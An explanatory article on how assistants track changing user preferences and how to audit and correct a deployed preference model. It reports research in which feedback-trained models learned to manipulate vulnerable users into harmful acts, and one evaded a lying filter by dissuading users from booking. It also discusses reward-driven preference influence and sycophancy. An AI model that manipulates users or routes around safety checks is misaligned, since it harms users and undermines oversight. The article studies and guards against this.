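Since one plain sentence helps so much, an assistant could either ask the user about their preferences or wait for a correction. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, using simulated users who asked an agent to do household tasks or choose products. The agent kept notes on each user. Once it had learned the users' preferences, the researchers replaced them with new ones, let the agent learn again, and then tested it without feedback.

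| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand did worse than one with no memory. It asked when unsure, but its old notes made it confident, so it rarely asked and kept making the same mistakes. It did better in shopping, perhaps because each product had several features, so it still had something to ask about. Before the swap, asking had helped the agent avoid early mistakes with an unfamiliar user in both settings.

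Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent that never receives corrections can keep making mistakes indefinitely after a user's preferences change, while an agent that receives them can make only about one mistake per change. The second result assumes that the user corrects every mistake and that the correction reveals the right action. The simulated users did correct mistakes, but many ChatGPT users say nothing when they get a poor answer.

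The agent also has to work out how broadly a correction applies. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a user who normally drinks Coke asks for tea when sleepy. An agent that replaces "Coke" with "tea" in its notes will get the next request wrong when the user isn't sleepy. *TellOnce* (2026) stores each correction to a coding agent as a rule with a stated scope, which later corrections can revise. *SPRInG* (2026) tries to separate lasting changes from noise by retraining a user's model only on interactions that differ enough from what it has already learned. *AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations to test whether an assistant keeps, adds and changes memories when it should.

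All of these methods need some sign that a preference has changed. An assistant could also occasionally check a high-confidence preference with the user, say once in every 50 times it relies on that preference. Like labelling a random sample of messages on a schedule, this would catch changes that have given no sign, though it would mean asking a few unnecessary questions.

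## Systems that influence the preferences they learn

Sometimes an assistant changes the preferences it is learning, though methods for tracking preferences treat such changes as independent of the assistant. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* describes a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The table shows how many said, before and after the trial, that they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues.

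| Topic of conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

If a model was well calibrated for the first group at the start, its observed-to-expected ratio after the month would be 1.37. An analyst could correct the average prediction by adding about 0.5 to every predicted log-odds, but the model would then be calibrated to a preference that the conversations had helped to create. A system's predictions of people's preferences can therefore be accurate because the system influenced those preferences, much as a bad prognosis can come true because doctors withhold treatment.

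### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ covers everything about a person that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the transition rule becomes

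T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′. The AI's actions can now change the person as well as the world.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can either leave a user named Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. The rewards he assigns depend on whether he is a conspiracy theorist when he judges.

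| Who judges | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and the system tries to maximise the sum of his rewards over ten steps, each judged by Bob as he is at that step. Leaving him alone gives a reward of 10 per step, for a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800, so the best plan is to convert him. A reward model that predicted Bob's rating perfectly at every step wouldn't prevent this, because the plan relies on those predictions being right.

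No plan is best according to both Bobs, so someone has to decide whose judgement counts.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Three of them differ only in which θ judges the action at time t:

- Real-time reward: Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), judged by the person at that moment.
- Initial reward: Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), judged by the person at the start.
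- Final reward: Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), judged by the person at the end.

Two more examples help show where the objectives fail. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. In the other, a recommender can offer clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommender later.

| Objective | What it does to ordinary Bob | Main failure |
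|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Rewards any change that pays off later |
| Final reward | Converts him, even with only one step | Ignores objections he had beforehand |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Natural shifts (judged by the person he would have been without the AI) | Leaves him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
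| Constrained real-time reward (the AI may not alter how his preferences develop) | Leaves him alone | Rules out welcome influence too |
| Myopic reward (looks one step ahead) | Leaves him alone | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward (one θ chosen as correct) | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD (no possible Bob may do worse than if the AI did nothing) | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

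Initial reward fails in Derek's case. His initial preferences favour becoming a poet, so the system encourages him to become one, and he ends up miserable in the life he first wanted. This failure is easy to miss because a system that ignores any later change in preferences would seem to have no reason to cause one.

Privileged reward would work if developers knew the right θ. One candidate, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can collect ratings from these hypothetical people, so a company can't calibrate a model to their preferences.

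Some existing systems roughly match cases in the table. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time reward case. Standard RLHF resembles the final reward case, because raters judge a response after reading it, when any flattery or persuasion has already affected them.

### Does updating to current preferences reward influence?

The worry about recalibration can be set out as an argument:

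1. An assistant's behaviour can change what its users prefer.
2. The company keeps updating its model to match users' current preferences.
3. Training favours behaviour that scores well under the updated model.
4. Some changes in users' preferences make high scores easier to earn.
5. Therefore, training can favour behaviour that changes users in those ways, even if they would have objected beforehand.

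The first premise has good support, at least for emotional matters. In the OpenAI trial, after adjustment for initial preference, the odds of choosing an AI afterwards were about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal group. But the groups differed at the start by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because the analysis kept only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The answers also describe what people said they would do rather than what they did.

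The same researchers ran two shorter experiments in which people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who got the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who got a human. People who had asked for a human but got the AI also shifted their preference towards AI, though they didn't rate its empathy significantly higher than other participants rated a human's. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) likewise found that personalised AI advice changed people's behaviour but didn't detectably change how they evaluated the AI. Someone monitoring only satisfaction scores in that study would have missed the influence.

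The evidence on recommender systems is older and less direct. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing their feeds changed the emotions they expressed, and a study before the 2018 American election in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. Neither study directly shows a recommender changing preferences, because the first measured expressed emotion and leaving Facebook removes friends' posts as well as the algorithm that ranks them. The paper also cites evidence that recommenders make people's consumption more alike. That could mean their tastes converged, or just that they saw less variety.

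### What kind of update matters

The second premise is too broad. Refitting a reward model on new choices could teach a policy to prefer a manipulative answer, but recalibrating it wouldn't by itself, because recalibration doesn't reorder responses.

A classifier with a threshold is more exposed to this feedback loop. Suppose an assistant suggests talking to a friend whenever it estimates a more than 80% chance that the user would choose a human for personal issues. In the OpenAI trial's personal group, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. If the company recalibrated on those answers, the estimate for a typical user would drop below the threshold and the suggestions would stop. Users might then rely on the assistant more, and the next recalibration would lower the estimate again.

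Regular retraining doesn't necessarily undo a bad influence either. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, a company that asks him what he wants will learn that he wants more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

### Can training find the influence?

The third premise leads to the conclusion only if training connects an action now with a reward later. With Bob, that connection has to span at least three steps, because over two steps converting him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average long-run reward after it is higher than the best available without it.

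Most RLHF optimizes reward only up to the end of one response or conversation, which removes some of these incentives. It doesn't remove the incentive for influence that earns reward immediately, such as the flattery that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o produced. The time horizon a system is optimized over also isn't always obvious. If a company tests two versions for a month and keeps the one with better ratings at the end, its choice can reward influence that built up over the month, even if the training algorithm only optimized single replies. A longer horizon sometimes helps, because it lets the optimization account for delayed harms. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

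Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. The model learned to recognise that 2%, mostly from clues about their character, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

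Averages would hardly reveal this manipulation. If it raised the thumbs-up rate among the 2% from 30% to 95%, the overall rate would rise by only 1.3 percentage points. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity couldn't distinguish the 2% model from the original. Adding safety training data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. In another setting, a filter stopped a model from lying about failed flight bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

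These results show that a system can learn through training to find people whose approval is easy to win. They are weaker evidence that it learns to change people, since the vulnerable users were already vulnerable. The users were also simulated. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two.

### Does influence pay?

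The fourth premise depends on what the company counts as success. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks.

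In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt more distress at parting from the AI (by 6.0 points) and wanted future AI companionship more (by 5.8 points). They didn't find these versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better after the month. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on how much people wanted AI companionship a month later.

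A company that updated its model on engagement ratings would therefore reward warmth less as the weeks passed. One that updated on demand for companionship would reward it more, and could end up training the model to make people attached to something they liked less. Kirk and colleagues also conclude that first impressions, which are close to what most preference datasets record, overestimate people's long-term approval of this behaviour.

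Real feedback also provides some evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-ups than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier response. The user ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and some of those people may have wanted the AI to decide for them.

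The argument therefore supports the claim that a system can influence the preferences it learns, but how often this happens is unknown. There is some evidence for each premise, but no published experiment has followed real users through repeated rounds in which a company updated its reward model on preferences that its own assistant had changed.

### Welcome influence and frozen preferences

One objection is that many people use AI because they want it to change them. A student who first wants only the answer may come to enjoy the proof, and a good tutor should adapt. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from harm by asking whether the user ends up with false beliefs, judgements that aren't authentically their own, or actions that conflict with their values. By that standard, losing the ability to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS is harmless. The standard is sensible but hard to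 apply to a chat log, which rarely shows what someone's values were before the conversation.

Freezing a user's old preferences would keep the assistant from adapting to changes it had caused, but it can be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. If it refuses, it puts her past preference above her present one. Freezing can also do direct harm. If a therapy chatbot's reward model were learned from a patient who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought and then frozen, the chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns after the patient began to doubt them.

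A more promising reply is to ask people which changes they endorse. *PRISM-X* shows that this is practical on a small scale, since it let its 530 participants revise their old statements. But the person who answers is the one who has changed, so conspiracy-theorist Bob would endorse his conversion. Sharma and colleagues found real users somewhat like him. They had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Being aware of the influence may not help much either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, people who received advice based on their personal context reported feeling more influenced, but this didn't seem to make them resist.

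It would be better to ask both before and after. If a student says in September that they would like to enjoy proofs and says in June that they are glad they do, there is little reason to object. This is close to ParetoUD, under which influence is acceptable only if every version of the person prefers the result to no AI at all. When the two answers conflict, as Bob's do, asking can't settle which to follow, so it makes more sense to examine how the preference changed. A change that depended on false claims or hidden persuasion deserves less weight than one that followed from accurate information.

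### What calibration data leave open

Calibration data can show that preferences have changed if the same people judge the same kinds of choices at different times. With random assignment, as in the OpenAI trial, the data can also show that the assistant caused the change, but not whether the change was legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues demonstrate this with a second story that has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates the nudge −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she rates it 100 and wishes the AI would always nudge her. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to Bob's conversion, but any rule that uses only the rewards and transition probabilities must treat the two cases alike. A calibration curve contains even less information than those rewards and probabilities,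 so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the cases either.

The company needs evidence besides the ratings, such as what the assistant said, whether it was true, and what the user wanted beforehand. If each update overwrites the record of the user's earlier preferences, the company can't tell whether those preferences changed.

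## A worked plan for auditing and correcting a deployed preference model

This plan is for a hypothetical assistant that handles about a million conversations a month. An intent classifier estimates the probability that each user wants harmful help, and the assistant declines requests that score 0.3 or higher. The company trains each new version of the policy using a reward model that scores the assistant's responses. Most of the evidence for the seven steps below comes from medicine, lending and simulations, and nobody has tested the whole plan on a real assistant.

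| Step | What the company does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels a random sample of cases | Established statistics |
| 2 | Relabels the same cases at intervals | Proposal |
| 3 | Checks calibration by group and use | Used for clinical models |
| 4 | Runs a test that allows continual checking | Tested on simulated data and mortgages |
| 5 | Weighs errors by their consequences | Established for clinical models, a proposal for reward models |
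| 6 | Matches the correction to the fault | Partly tested, mostly on clinical models |
| 7 | Sets rules in advance for approving and reversing updates | Official guidance for medical devices, simulated for sepsis |

### Step one: label a random sample

Each month the company pays trained people to label a random sample of conversations, even if no monitor of unlabelled scores has raised an alarm.

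Finding the harmful requests that the classifier lets through takes many hours of review. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 of the conversations it doesn't flag. An audit of 10,000 such conversations would find about 10, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 500 to 1,800 missed requests per million unflagged conversations. Auditing 100,000 would narrow the interval to about 810 to 1,220. At two minutes per conversation, the smaller audit takes about 330 hours and the larger one 3,300.

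At these rates, mistaking even 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 for a harmful one would double the apparent number of misses. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are only about 20. To estimate how many real misses the labellers overlook, the company can mix known harmful conversations into their queue.

Extra sampling near the threshold makes the audit more efficient, up to a point. Suppose 980,000 unflagged conversations score below 0.1 and contain 392 misses, while 20,000 score between 0.1 and 0.3 and contain 608. The table shows three ways to allocate 10,000 labels.

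| Labels below 0.1 | Labels from 0.1 to 0.3 | Misses found | Standard error of the estimated total (true total 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 | 200 | 10 | 315 |
| 8,500 | 1,500 | 49 | 230 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 154 | 280 |

The company corrects for the extra sampling by weighting each labelled conversation by the number of conversations it represents. In the last row, a conversation from the lower band counts as 196 and one from the upper band as 4. The audit would find about 2 misses in the lower band and 152 in the upper, for a weighted total of 392 + 608 = 1,000. Without the weights, the company would estimate a miss rate of 1.5%, fifteen times too high.

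The even split finds the most misses but gives a worse estimate than the middle row, because each miss found in the lower band adds 196 to the estimated total. Extra sampling near the threshold doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to count the model's confident mistakes.

For the reward model, the company shows people two of the current policy's responses to a random prompt and asks which they prefer. If the aim is to estimate the slope, and the slope is close to 1, the most informative pairs are those whose scores differ by about 2.4. About 120 of them estimate the slope as precisely as 270 pairs whose scores differ by 1. Extra sampling of near-ties helps little here, because equal scores give a predicted probability of 50% whatever the slope is.

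### Step two: relabel a fixed set

A change in the audit's results could come from the users or from the raters. To tell which, the company keeps 500 conversations and 500 response pairs out of all training data and mixes them unannounced into the labelling queue every quarter. The text of these items never changes, so any change in their labels beyond chance must come from the raters or their instructions.

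Suppose raters choose the shorter response in 40% of the fixed pairs in January and 50% in July. Chance would typically move that figure by about three points, so the raters' judgements have probably changed. If the company has half the July raters work from January's instructions, and that half also chooses the shorter response 50% of the time, new instructions aren't the reason for the change.

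The raters' tastes may have changed along with everyone else's, in which case the reward model should change too. The company can check this by having a random panel of users judge the fixed pairs as well, from the start. If the users' choices also change, preferences have probably changed. If only the raters' choices change, the company should look at how it recruits and trains raters.

The fixed set is less informative about intent. It can show that labellers have become stricter about a question on lethal doses, but not that more of the people who ask it now mean harm.

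Medicine has a similar problem with changing standards. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a prostate cancer calculator that underestimated risk in later patients. One likely reason is that pathologists had changed how they graded tumours and so recorded more high-grade disease. Another is that doctors had begun taking twelve tissue samples instead of six. Having present-day pathologists regrade old slides would help separate the two explanations, much as relabelling old conversations would for an assistant.

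### Step three: check each group and use

Errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose the classifier predicts 750 harmful requests in English and 250 in Hindi, and the audit's weighted estimates are 600 and 400. The overall observed-to-expected ratio is 1, but the classifier overestimates harm in English (a ratio of 0.8) and underestimates it in Hindi (1.6).

A change in where a company or hospital uses a model can also look like a fault in the model. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt's hospital that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the median jumped, to 136 for the period afterwards, because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader population. Among the kinds of patients the model had covered before, the median was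 still only 22.

The company should therefore check the classifier and the reward model separately for each major language and for uses such as homework, coding, fiction and health. This is feasible for the reward model, since ten groups need about 1,200 well-chosen comparisons. For the classifier, labelling 200 refusals per group is enough to estimate the share of mistaken refusals to within about seven percentage points. Misses are much harder to compare across groups, because ten misses spread over ten languages leave about one per language. The company would have to combine several months of audits or accept that it can detect only large differences.

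Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It makes sense to name a few important groups in advance and to check any surprising result in other groups against fresh data.

Wrong predictions for a group don't by themselves justify giving it its own intercept. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that adjusting the intercept for a population can amount to adding a coefficient for race, which needs a strong causal justification. If a classifier misreads Hindi, a temporary correction for Hindi is reasonable. But raising every score for users from one country because more requests from there have been harmful would penalise people for what others from that country did.

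### Step four: test continually without constant false alarms

The false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test applies only to a single test. If a company tests a stable model every month on fresh data, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that with daily checks a false alarm within the year is almost certain.

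A test based on betting avoids this. The analyst starts with one pretend dollar and bets against the model's probabilities, at odds that would be fair if those probabilities were right. If the model is calibrated, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks. The analyst raises an alarm if it reaches $20.

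Suppose the reward model gives its preferred response a 73% chance of being chosen in each of a series of comparisons, and the analyst suspects the true figure is 60%. The analyst starts with $1 and multiplies the total by 0.60/0.73, or 0.82, each time people choose that response, and by 0.40/0.27, or 1.48, each time they choose the other. If 73% is right, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If 60% is right, the money tends to grow, and it reaches $20 after about 76 comparisons. If the true figure is 70% and the analyst bets on that, reaching $20 takes about 1,300 comparisons.

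Rare harms take longer to detect. If the miss rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000, an analyst who bets on exactly that change needs about 7,700 randomly chosen conversations, so a monthly audit of 10,000 would usually be enough. In practice the analyst doesn't know the size of the change, so they divide the dollar among several bets, which slows detection somewhat.

The method can also allow for extra sampling near the threshold. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) describes how to choose which cases to label while keeping this kind of guarantee. *Bet on Features* (2026) extends the betting approach to calibration within groups, though for forecasts of quantities rather than yes-or-no events.

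Farran's version tests whether a model's calibration has changed. It starts new bets at every step because nobody knows when a change will come. On 10,000 simulated data streams, it raised false alarms in 3.8%. On average, it detected a sudden change after 77 cases, a gradual one after 189, and one that began in a small part of the data after 1,919. ADWIN, the adaptive window from the Veterans Affairs section, did better, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases for the same three changes. ADWIN's advantage may not last in longer use, because its false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover an unlimited stream. Farran's test doesn't detect miscalibration that was present from the start, and it raises an alarm even if calibration improves.

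The assistant needs separate tests for the intercept and the slope because they call for different responses. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, built such tests for models that predict which borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, which raises the number of early repayments but doesn't necessarily change which borrowers make them. Xu's slope test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and uses only the information about which loans were repaid. A separate test tracks the intercept, with a small tolerance so that a trivial error doesn't eventually set it off.

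In data from 2016 to 2025, the intercept test raised an alarm in January 2018 both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one left unchanged. The main slope test raised no alarm for either model, but a more sensitive rule, which looks for any change in slope, signaled a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018.

For the intent classifier, the intercept test would react to a surge of harmful requests, and the slope test would react if the classifier became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The reward model needs only the slope test, since its intercept reflects only the order of the responses.

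The guarantee depends on assumptions that real data can break. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through detectors of this family, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. The automatic response to those alarms did the most damage. The paper recommends reporting how often a detector goes off on clean data. Before relying on a test, the company should run it on months with no known faults. An alarm should start an investigation, not an automatic update.

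### Step five: weigh errors by consequence

A real fault may still be too small to matter. Net benefit, which weighed necessary treatments against unnecessary ones in the clinical examples, can do the same for refusals:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × p_t / (1 − p_t).

TP is the number of harmful requests the assistant declines, FP the number of harmless ones it declines, N the total number of requests, and p_t the threshold. With p_t at 0.3, the last fraction is 3/7, so the company considers seven wrongful refusals as bad as three missed harms.

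Suppose the assistant declines 10,000 requests a month, of which 4,000 are harmful and 6,000 harmless. Its net benefit, multiplied by N, is 4,000 − 6,000 × 3/7, or about 1,430 harmful requests stopped after allowing for wrongful refusals. The audit shows that the classifier's scores are too high, and a new intercept would let through 3,000 of the declined requests, 300 of them harmful. The total would rise to 3,700 − 3,300 × 3/7, or about 2,290, even though the assistant would miss 300 more harmful requests.

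The result depends on how the company values the two errors. If it considered one missed harm as bad as 19 wrongful refusals, the same update would reduce net benefit from about 3,680 to 3,530. The company should decide on this trade-off before it sees how each update scores. A mild intervention, such as a banner with a crisis line, justifies a much lower threshold than a refusal. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* used thresholds of about 0.1% to 0.5% for a condition that affected about 0.11% of the older adults it studied.

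Comparing two versions of the classifier takes few labels, because any difference in net benefit comes from the requests they treat differently. In the example, the update is worthwhile if fewer than 30% of the 3,000 newly accepted requests are harmful. Labelling a random 300 of them would give an estimate of about 10%, give or take 3.4 points, which is well below that threshold.

Net benefit has good support in medicine. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 papers, found that recent ones recommend measures like net benefit over plain accuracy. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* found that recalibrated models generally had higher net benefit than the originals.

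The formula doesn't fit a reward model used for training, because that model has no threshold. One proposal is to ask raters how much worse the wrongly preferred response is, and give a dangerous medical error more weight than a dull joke. Another proposed test, more direct but more expensive, is to train two small policies, one with each version of the reward model, and have people compare their responses.

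### Find the cause before recalibrating

Even when an error matters, recalibration may be the wrong response. Swaminathan and colleagues argue against "reflexive recalibration", which means adjusting a model without asking why it is miscalibrated. They imagine that Hospital A develops a model to predict whether cancer will return after surgery, and that its predictions are wrong at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital A's approach is the usual one, a version recalibrated at Hospital B will be worse almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's approach, the recalibrated version will soon be wrong even at Hospital B.

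An AI company could make the same mistake by recalibrating to a rating agency it is about to replace. But a full investigation takes time, and users suffer from the error in the meantime. The paper's evidence is a set of examples, and in most of them researchers proposed a plausible cause without proving it. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that the necessary data and expertise may not be available, and say that even a partial explanation helps.

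A reasonable compromise is a temporary intercept that expires after, say, 60 days unless someone has identified the cause. The company shouldn't use one when its own intervention may have changed the outcomes, because a simple correction can then do harm, as in the sepsis example.

### Step six: match the correction to the fault

| What the checks show | Probable fault | Correction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
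| Intent scores are too high or too low throughout | Harmful requests have become rarer or more common | New intercept | Clinical models |
| Reward probabilities are too extreme, but the ranking is good | Overconfidence | New slope | Clinical models |
| The reward model often prefers the worse response | The policy's responses no longer resemble the training data | New comparisons and a refit | Simulated preferences |
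| Errors are concentrated in one language or use | Too little training data of that kind | Temporary correction, then more data | Proposal |
| Labels on the fixed set change, but users' choices don't | Raters or instructions have changed | Fix the rating process and leave the model alone | Proposal |
| Scores jump on the day of a software release | Missing or altered inputs | Repair the inputs | Clinical systems |
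| Fewer users come to harm after seeing a warning | None, because the warning works | Keep the warning and estimate the risk without it | Clinical simulations |
| Users increasingly want what the assistant has encouraged | The assistant may have influenced them | Pause the update and read the conversations | Proposal |
| Calibration is worse, but almost no decisions change | None that matters yet | Record it and wait | Proposal |

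When several faults occur together, the order of repair matters. The company should fix broken inputs and inconsistent labels first, because fixing them later would invalidate any intercept or slope already estimated from them. It should then check the ranking, which recalibration can't improve. Xu's plan for mortgages makes a similar division, with recalibration for a fault in the intercept and a review of the model for a fall in the slope.

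### Step seven: decide the rules in advance

The company should set the standard for accepting an update before it sees the results, because people who have spent months on the update have reasons to find it acceptable. Medical device makers already do something similar. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which changes it intends to make to an AI device, how it will test each one, and what the benefits and risks are. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is not legally binding.

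Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, the manufacturer specifies what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift, and whether software or people will carry out each update. If an update fails the preset criteria and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer records it and doesn't release the update. The FDA also asks for comparisons with both the latest version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update only had to stay within one point of the previous version's accuracy, ten updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule.

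In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) turned such a plan into software and tested it on a model that detects sepsis. After each round of retraining, AEGIS issues one of four decisions about the new model: approve, approve with extra monitoring, send to clinicians for review, or reject. A separate alarm covers the model already in use. The researchers ran eleven rounds on past hospital records and, from the seventh round on, altered the data to provoke different decisions.

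| Rounds | Data | Sensitivity of the new model | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | Approve | No |
| 7 | Another hospital | 0.809 | Approve with extra monitoring | No |
| 8 | Training data contaminated by another hospital's | 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
| 9 | 100 patients with distorted measurements | 0.697 | Approve | Yes |
| 10 | Clean | 0.824 | Approve | No |
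| 11 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | Reject | Yes |

Round 8 shows the value of a fixed reference. The new model's sensitivity was above the minimum but 0.021 below the first model's, and the rules allowed a drop of only 0.015. Round 9 is less reassuring, because AEGIS approved a new model that was slightly worse than the one it had just sent for review. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler version of the rules, without the alarm, would have sent this model for review too. An AI company would do better to let an alarm speed up the review of a replacement without relaxing the standard.

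In round 11 the new model was unusable and the old one was also at risk, so the company needs a fallback that depends on neither, such as human review of borderline requests.

The simulation mainly shows that the rules work as written, since the researchers designed the later rounds to trigger them. A separate test used real differences between two hospitals. At the preset threshold, the drift detector caught none of them in batches of 100 patients, 11% in batches of 200 and all in batches of 500, with no false alarms. It uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a pure conditional shift.

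Rules set in advance can also determine how much to spend on updates. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans to compare four update policies for a model that predicts loan defaults. They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, and tested the policies on each year from 2010 to 2018.

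| Policy | Average AUC | Average ECE | Average yearly change in AUC plus ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when drift passes a threshold | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The last policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. It achieved more than half of the improvement in AUC for about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining. Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that this policy was the most stable, but the confidence intervals for stability overlap, and their measure counts improvements as instability. They also chose the thresholds using the same years they tested the policies on, which a company couldn't do in advance. Yearly recalibration cost less and produced better calibration, so it is the better choice if calibration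 is the main concern.

For the invented assistant, the monitoring team could approve a change of up to 0.5 in the classifier's intercept, which multiplies or divides the predicted odds of harm by at most 1.65. A new slope or a correction for one group would need a second team's approval, and a refitted reward model would go through the same review as a new policy. Moving the refusal threshold changes how the company trades missed harms against wrongful refusals, so whoever is responsible for that trade-off should make the decision, not the monitoring team.

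The company would reverse an update if the next audit found that it had a lower net benefit than the previous version would have had on the same requests. It would also reverse an update if expert testers reported a serious problem, even if the measurements looked good. To reverse a recalibration, the company restores one or two numbers, but reversing a reward model update is harder because any policy trained with that model keeps what it learned. The company therefore has to store each policy with the reward model used to train it, and restore both.
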